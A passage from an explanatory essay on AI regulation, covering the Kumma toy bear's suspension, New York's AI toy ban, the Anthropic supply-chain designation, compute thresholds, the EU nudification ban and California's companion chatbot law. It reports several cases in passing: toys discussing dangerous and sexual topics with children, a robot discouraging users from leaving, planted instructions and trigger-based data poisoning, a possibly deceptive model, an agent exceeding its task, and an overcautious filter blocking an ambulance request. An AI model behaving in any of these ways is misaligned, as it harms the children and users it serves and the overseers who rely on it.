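FoloToy resumed sales after about a week of review, and Kumma was back on its website by 27 November. According to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance (AFP in Malay Mail, 2025).

However, Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that FoloToy's web page listed two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 that same month. Despite the headline, neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. In March 2026, FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked.

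FoloToy's claim that it moved to ByteDance is plausible, but nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed it, and the name of a platform doesn't establish which model was answering. Landymore suggests three explanations for the continued GPT-5.1 claim: FoloToy may be lying, it may have opened a new account under another name, or it may be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, in which case the GPT-5.1 label would still be wrong.

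FoloToy did not need OpenAI to stay in business. Its customers could already switch Kumma to another company's model before the suspension, and FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* says the company's toys do not rely on any single provider by default. OpenAI has since restricted one indirect route to its own models. From 20 November 2026, a service that gives other companies direct access to them needs OpenAI's approval, but this requirement cannot stop a toymaker from using models from Mistral or ByteDance.

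PIRG tested the bear again in December 2025 and found that it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about kink, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica article. FoloToy says it tightened its content rules and the safeguards in its cloud software, and that it chose to pause sales without any regulator requiring it. OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy probably added to the pressure, but so did the bad publicity just before Christmas, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

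### Laws on AI toys

A toy could comply with OpenAI's rules on minors and still do things that critics object to, because those rules deal mainly with harmful content, such as sexual roleplay and dangerous challenges. Another toy in PIRG's tests, the robot Miko 3, sometimes discouraged researchers from leaving when they said they had to go. In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay objects that AI toys invade children's privacy, create false trust and displace time with other people.

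New York has instead banned the toys for five years. The law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in November 2026, stops companies from making, distributing or selling toys with built-in AI chatbots in the state. Hughes (2026) reports in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that Hochul accused some of these toys of "saying harmful things, planting ideas". Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026), which draws on the governor's announcement, says the law takes effect 90 days after signing, too late for Christmas. The state's Attorney General will enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

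The ban covers any toy with a chatbot, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by changing suppliers. It also covers toys that behave well, and it applies in only one state.

Federal action has been slower. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. A month later two senators proposed a ban on AI companions for minors. In March 2026 a group of senators asked the commission to use its full authority against unfair or deceptive practices involving AI toys. In their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they complained that sellers often claim educational benefits without evidence.

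### A customer that rejects the limits

FoloToy, a small customer, broke its supplier's rules. In early 2026 the US defence department, a very large customer, objected to its own supplier's rules.

ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks companies' policies, reports that the department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security as of 27 February. Anthropic had refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the entry, those affected include federal agencies and defence contractors, and contracting officers may face restrictions or heightened scrutiny. The entry describes the position on that date, so it doesn't show whether the designation still stands or how a court would view it.

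A defence department has good reasons to dislike such terms. Laws already govern surveillance and the use of force, and the officials who apply them answer to an elected government, while a software company answers to its owners. The terms may also be hard to apply. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a drone is fully autonomous if one soldier oversees fifty of them, and a commander would not want the supplier to do so by suspending an account during an operation.

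Anthropic's refusal is defensible too. A supplier may know better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes, and can reasonably decline to sell it for work where a mistake can kill someone. Surveillance law also leaves a gap, because much of it dates from when agencies had too few staff to read everything they could lawfully collect, and a model removes that limit without breaking any law. Turning down a contract also does not stop the government from buying another model or building its own.

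If the department had only ended its contract, the dispute would have been an ordinary commercial one. The designation goes further because it can discourage other organisations from using Anthropic's models. The statute it relies on, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that an adversary sabotages or subverts a military system. An openly stated refusal is not sabotage in any ordinary sense. The department could answer that a supplier able to withdraw a model at a critical moment is a risk whatever its motives, but that would be true of any company that keeps control of its model, whether or not it limits military use.

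Anthropic's current general policy is much broader than the two disputed restrictions. It bans the use of its models for targeting, battlefield management and tracking people without their consent. But Anthropic may agree different restrictions with a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate, so readers can't tell from the published policy what a military contract would allow. OpenAI now requires its approval for national security work, prohibits mass domestic surveillance and insists on human judgement in decisions to use force. A defence department that moved to OpenAI would therefore still face written limits on both subjects, though their effect would depend largely on how OpenAI interpreted them.

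### Whether companies should set the limits

Usage policies raise the same question of authority for civilian customers. Suppliers write them alone and can change them at any time. OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen sets of changes since February 2021. A customer that thinks OpenAI has judged it wrongly can appeal only to OpenAI. If a few suppliers provide the best models, their preferences can also work almost like law. For example, Anthropic's ban on sexually explicit content applies to a romance novelist as well as a toymaker, although the novelist's work is legal.

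However, OpenAI cut off FoloToy within a day, while New York's ban came a year later and won't take effect until February 2027. A supplier can also act against a customer in another country, which an American regulator might struggle to do. And if suppliers sold their models without any limits, a toymaker's customers would depend entirely on the toymaker for protection until legislators acted.

It seems reasonable for a supplier to decide which uses it will sell its model for, as other businesses do. These limits are a poor substitute for law where customers can easily switch suppliers, because they can then do whatever the least careful supplier allows. The limits work better where a customer needs one particular model, or where the strongest suppliers all have similar rules.

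Suppliers could also make their suspensions more effective by announcing them and confirming which products still use their models. Months after the Kumma report, a parent could not tell whether the toy bear ran on GPT-5.1, and Miko 3's packaging and product page did not name its model. Cross argues that people should be able to find out which model they are talking to.

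## Does regulation by use still work?

Use-based regulation makes duties depend on what people use a system for, regardless of what its model can do or who built it. This still works for harms that depend on the setting, such as biased hiring decisions, but it works poorly for flaws in the model itself, because one flaw can reach thousands of products whose makers cannot see it. Legislators have therefore added rules about models and developers. They have also begun to define products in law by both their purpose and what they can do.

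### Why the setting matters

The same model can write a bedtime story, draft a contract and fix a program. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that each use raises its own concerns. The story may be unsuitable for a child, the contract may contain invented facts, and the program may have a security hole. A rule broad enough to cover all three would have to leave out the details that make each one risky. The uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size, which are easy to measure but are a poor guide to the harm. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators choose their targets by what a system does and its effects.

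Specific uses are also easier to test. A hiring tool has a clear objective and a limited range of inputs, so testers can reproduce each other's results. Nobody can test a general-purpose model as a whole this way, because each company's prompts and further training change how it behaves, even on the same task.

Existing regulators also know their own sectors. The FDA has good reason to count a medical device as a failure if it sends everyone to the emergency department. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about copyright and biological weapons. Specialists in each field have spent decades developing their own tests, and the two fields tolerate very different amounts of risk, so a method that works in one may do harm in the other.

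Rules tied to a particular technique can also become outdated quickly. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one method of altering DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. According to Wang and colleagues, the resulting crops fell outside the rules and may be at least as risky.

The software industry made a version of this case in September 2022, when ten trade associations, including BSA, urged the EU to keep general-purpose AI out of the AI Act (BSA, 2022). They said including it would place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and harm open-source development. ChatGPT came out two months later, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models to a law that Boine and Rolnick describe as built around "end uses and intended purposes".

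Wang and colleagues, like the associations, prefer to regulate uses, but they do not want to excuse model developers, because only a few large developers control the core of the technology and their customers depend on them.

### One flaw, thousands of products

Suppose 10,000 companies have built products on the same model, and someone discovers a prompt that gets past its refusals. Most of the products are things like shopping assistants, so use-based rules may not require their makers to look for the flaw. Even if all the companies did look, they would be repeating the same search, and none of them could retrain the model, whereas the developer could retrain it once for everyone.

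In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe several flaws of this kind, including instructions planted on web pages and poisoned training data that makes a model misbehave when it encounters a certain trigger. They warn that any of these could make countless systems fail at once, even if the model has no exceptional abilities.

They also argue that some dangerous tendencies arise during training and that customers have little chance of detecting them. A haulage firm that ranks job applicants with someone else's model can compare the rankings, but it can't discover whether the model would deceive its users under pressure. Putting the legal duty on users makes little sense if the fear is that a model might defraud them.

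Some harms occur outside any declared use. A developer that runs its newest model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, has not sold it or stated a purpose to a customer. The same is true of a developer that lets a foreign government steal its methods.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's last complaint is about cost. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions with a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Its definition of a decision included small choices on the way to a larger one. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might therefore have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. (The example in the paper is a small business, although by the paper's own account the bill exempted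 small businesses that only used AI.)

This is a good objection to the Texas bill but a weaker one to use-based rules in general, because a legislature can define "decision" more narrowly. The EU tries to do this by exempting minor tasks, but the exemption fits general assistants badly.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with the most advanced systems, and they leave tools that process insurance claims or recognise faces to other rules. Wang and colleagues would allow rules about technology itself under three conditions:

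- Rules about uses and effects are demonstrably impractical for the risk.
- The harm is severe and plausible, and it results from the technology or the way somebody has configured it.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

They accept that catastrophic misuse might qualify, but they want regulators to consider controls outside AI first. To attack people with a disease, someone has to turn an idea into a genome, the genome into a live organism, and the organism into something that spreads. Several of these steps need materials and laboratories, so governments can screen orders and license researchers regardless of what help a chatbot gives. This protection would weaken if AI found a route that used ordinary materials. It is also largely missing for cyberattacks, which may require only a computer.

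### Rules triggered by training compute

A legislator who wants to regulate models has to decide which ones. The usual answer is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token of text. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × 10⁹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²²

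operations, or roughly 10²³. The European Commission uses 10²³ as an indication that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in a guide to legal definitions for Aspen Digital, explain that the figure is only a starting point. A model that can only transcribe speech or compose music stays outside the definition even if its training took more.

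The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models for the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and open-source developers lose their exemption from the documentation duties. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model against hostile use, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

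These duties fall on the company that can retrain the model, whatever its customers plan to do. The developer also knows how many operations the training used, so it can usually tell whether it is covered. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can track who is buying large amounts of computing power, prepare for the models likely to result, and spare ordinary users the paperwork. Caputo feared that this approach was losing its justification because developers were turning away from ever larger training runs on raw text. Those runs continue, but the other methods developers now use have made compute a less reliable guide to a model's ability.

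In September 2024, it became clear that a threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. That month, California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI released o1, a model whose answers improve when it has more time to work on a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A company can also connect a modest model to better tools, or run hundreds of copies together, without adding to its training compute.

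A threshold can also cover harmless models. Wang and colleagues mention climate models, which use a great deal of computing power. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more developers whose models are far from the most advanced.

It is also open to dispute whether a developer should count the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that it had to restart. Two American states could adopt the same threshold but count differently, so that a model was covered in one and not in the other. Lenhart and colleagues note that developers may aim to finish just below the threshold, and that the Commission can change its guidance more easily than legislators can amend the Act, although the guidance will probably always lag a little behind the technology.

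A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, whatever its size. This would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, although it seems better targeted. Tests are also hardest to interpret during training, when a dangerous ability may first appear. Compute is easier to defend as an easy way to decide who has to run tests than as a measure of what is dangerous.

### Rules for the company

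Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole. Their sample legal wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

On one view, AI developers are more like banks than drug companies because they change their models constantly. A drug company's later conduct usually can't make a pill it has already shipped more dangerous, so regulators can approve the pill. A bank's products can become unsafe overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank.

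Supervising the company would cover risks that no model test can find, such as careless vetting of staff or poor protection of secret methods. It would also avoid arguments about whether further training or a new set of tools creates a new model, which somebody has to decide if a law requires a safety report for each one. A company could instead report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training or running, and report separately before a major change.

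The required duties could range from publishing safety information to something like the supervision of nuclear power stations. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict they should be and say they might disagree with each other. (Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after writing the paper.)

They convincingly answer the objection that a company might split its spending between subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and very few companies could plausibly try this.

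The other objection is harder to rebut. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, many of their suppliers will never spend $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no "very good answer" to this, beyond protecting critical infrastructure better. Such a law would also not cover FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma teddy bear, or any employer that ranks job applicants.

The proposal also depends partly on purpose, because its sample definition covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks. A developer could dispute having that aim, much as a supplier of office software disputes the software's intended purpose, but a company spending billions on a general model would struggle to do so convincingly.

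American law has moved in this direction. By August 2026, three states had passed laws on safety frameworks for the most advanced AI, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. ARI also reported that the federal government was regularly preventing releases of such models without specifying its criteria. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that in June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a national law, the White House issued an executive order, and two members of Congress circulated a bipartisan draft.

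A law of this kind can still require too little. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. A company can easily satisfy a duty to publish and follow a safety plan if it can rewrite the plan.

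### The ban on "nudification" systems

Earlier in 2026, people used Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to make thousands of nude images of real people, including children (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Grok is a general assistant, so a ban on apps sold for undressing people would not have covered it. The EU's rules for online platforms dealt mainly with how such images spread, which is why the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) supported a ban on creating them. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the amendments, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a "lacuna in the law".

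The ban was not in the Commission's original proposal for amending the AI Act. The Council and the Parliament added it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary. It took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. It covers child sexual abuse material, as well as realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Under the European Union's amending regulation, a provider may not put a system on the market in either of these cases:

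- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

The regulation bans an app that removes the clothes from people in photographs because of the app's purpose. It also bans a general image generator that does the same on a plain request, because of the generator's capabilities and missing safeguards. The generator can stay on the market if its provider adds good safeguards, and the regulation expressly leaves providers free to develop the underlying ability. The ban does not cover cartoons or nude images of people who have given explicit consent. A company that sells a tool for making consensual nude images needs a reliable way to collect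 and prove that consent.

The amending regulation suggests many safeguards that providers can choose from, including cleaner training data, training the model to refuse, filters, usage limits and a way for victims to report images. Wang and colleagues had suggested that requiring filters in image generators would be a reasonable exception to their preference for regulating uses. The EU's version should stay useful for longer than a filter requirement, because it sets a standard without prescribing a technique.

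It is hard to decide how reliable the safeguards must be. If people try 100,000 times a month to undress somebody with an image generator, and the safeguards fail once in a thousand attempts, the generator will produce 100 abusive images a month. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" this result, while the explanatory text accepts those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, judged against the best current methods. A regulator could reasonably find that these safeguards fail the first standard but meet the second. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

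Stricter safeguards will also block some lawful work. The amending regulation protects anatomical simulations and apps for trying on clothes, but filters are likely to misclassify these as banned material, just as a hospital chatbot's filter blocked someone asking where to send an ambulance.

A company that uses a general image generator breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the prohibited material. It may use a poorly safeguarded generator for lawful work, and it doesn't break the ban if the generator produces prohibited material by accident. The AI Act doesn't count people acting in a purely private capacity as deployers, so criminal law has to cover a teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph at home. Britain has also made it a crime to make or supply tools for generating such images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*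 (2026) explains the new offences to the police.

Fines for breaking the EU ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That is more than twice the maximum for breaching the high-risk rules. Enforcement may be uneven at first. Just before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework to enforce it. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi criticises legislators for rushing the ban through the wrong procedure, and points out that European companies can still export systems that are illegal at home.

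The method works here because, consent aside, the banned output is harmful in almost any setting. It would be hard to apply to investment advice, because a licensed adviser's chatbot can properly give advice that would be harmful coming from a shop's chatbot.

### When is a chatbot a companion?

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has applied since January 2026. In the version that legislators passed in 2025, the main definition depends on what a system can do, whether or not its operator advertises it as a friend. It covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

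Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also publish a procedure for handling conversations about suicide. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

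A definition based on ability alone would cover almost any system built on a modern language model, including a shop's assistant, so the law has three exemptions:

- **Business tools.** A bot is exempt if it is used only for customer service, a company's operations, research, technical help or similar work.
- **Video games.** A character is exempt if it keeps to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
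- **Voice assistants.** A stand-alone speaker is exempt if it doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

The exemption for business tools revives the old difficulty with purpose. Suppose a supermarket uses a chatbot only for customer service, but a lonely customer talks to it every night about her divorce. If her use counts, the supermarket could lose the exemption because of conversations it never wanted. If only the supermarket's use counts, the exemption covers a bot that has in practice become a companion.

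The exemption for video games has the opposite problem, because it depends on what the character *cannot* discuss. A character with a fixed script easily meets that condition, but one built on a language model probably doesn't, since instructions and filters make forbidden conversations less likely but not impossible. A court might depart from the ordinary meaning of "cannot" and read it as "has reasonable safeguards against", which would bring the rule close to Europe's treatment of image generators.

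Kumma would probably count as a companion chatbot, because it was built to befriend a child. General assistants such as ChatGPT probably would too, because many people use them for company, even though many others use them only for work. This seems right, since a suicidal user needs the same help however the product is advertised.

### Four harms compared

The table shows how well each type of rule would deal with four harms. The column on models assumes duties like the EU's for systemic risk, and the column on developers assumes a law like Ball and Ramakrishnan's that focuses on severe risks.

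| Harm | Rules on use | Rules on models | Rules on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer's tool ranks applicants unfairly | Good coverage | Some useful information for the employer | Almost none |
| A general chatbot gives unlicensed medical advice | Only if regulators treat the product as medical | Little | Little |
| A model helps someone attack a computer network | Punishment for the attacker afterwards | Good for the largest models | Good for the largest developers |
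| An agent acts beyond its task | Only if the task itself is regulated | Tests for the most serious cases | Mainly agents that the developer runs itself |

**Biased hiring** is the strongest example in favor of regulating AI by use. Bias depends on the job, the applicants and how the employer uses the system's ranking of them, and an employer can test for it without understanding the model. Discrimination law already covers biased hiring, and the EU's postponed high-risk duties will eventually cover it too.

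**Medical advice** shows the limits of rules about uses. Medical device law applies to a general chatbot only once regulators decide that the chatbot has a medical purpose, and the FDA's proposed competence tests would not determine whether it does. Rules aimed at catastrophes also do not cover harms as ordinary as wrong advice about a cough, even though a popular chatbot could give that advice to thousands of people.

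**Help with a cyberattack** is hard to regulate by declared use, because an attacker will not declare it. The developer is in the best position to test whether a model can give such help and to restrict it. But a small company could take an openly available model below the EU's threshold for systemic-risk duties and train it further for hacking. If the company spends too little to be covered by a law about large developers, and its customers lie about their plans, the main protections are criminal law and better network security.

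**An agent that exceeds its task** can cause harm that none of the rules cover. A refund agent that emails a customer's details to a stranger is probably not a high-risk system, since refunds aren't on the EU's list of sensitive uses. The model's developer may have tested for loss of control over powerful AI, but not for a mistake with one shop's email tool. The shop chose the agent's tools and could have withheld email, so it seems the natural party to hold responsible, but neither the high-risk rules nor the rules for models give it a duty to limit those tools. Data protection law would apply to the leaked details, but it would not help if the agent had deleted a supplier's files instead.

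The supplier could still sue, but the case might be slow and expensive. Under the American rule for component parts, a supplier of a part is generally liable only if the part itself was defective or the supplier played a substantial role in building it into the product. Wang and colleagues explain that the rule depends on a court being able to tell the part from the product. Once a company has retrained a model and added its own instructions and tools, it may be impossible to tell whose work caused the mistake.

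Regulating each model separately can also miss risks that arise when models are combined. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a powerful agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it. Tests of either alone might look reassuring, but the two together could be a serious threat.

### Where duties overlap

Other organisations face several sets of rules for the same harm. If a city council ranks job applicants with AI, the AI Act will require it to assess the effects on their fundamental rights, and the GDPR will probably require it to assess the effects on their privacy. Much of the material will be the same. The 2026 amendments let the council refer to or copy from the privacy assessment when it writes the rights assessment, and the AI Office will supply a template.

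Medical software has a similar problem, because device law and the AI Act both require risk management and documentation. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be limited. Legislators went further for industrial machinery and moved it largely out of the AI Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

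Some overlap in requirements is worth keeping, because a developer that tests its model for bias in general and an employer that tests its own rankings are looking for different faults. But requiring both to describe the same training data is wasteful, especially since the employer would have to ask the developer for the description.
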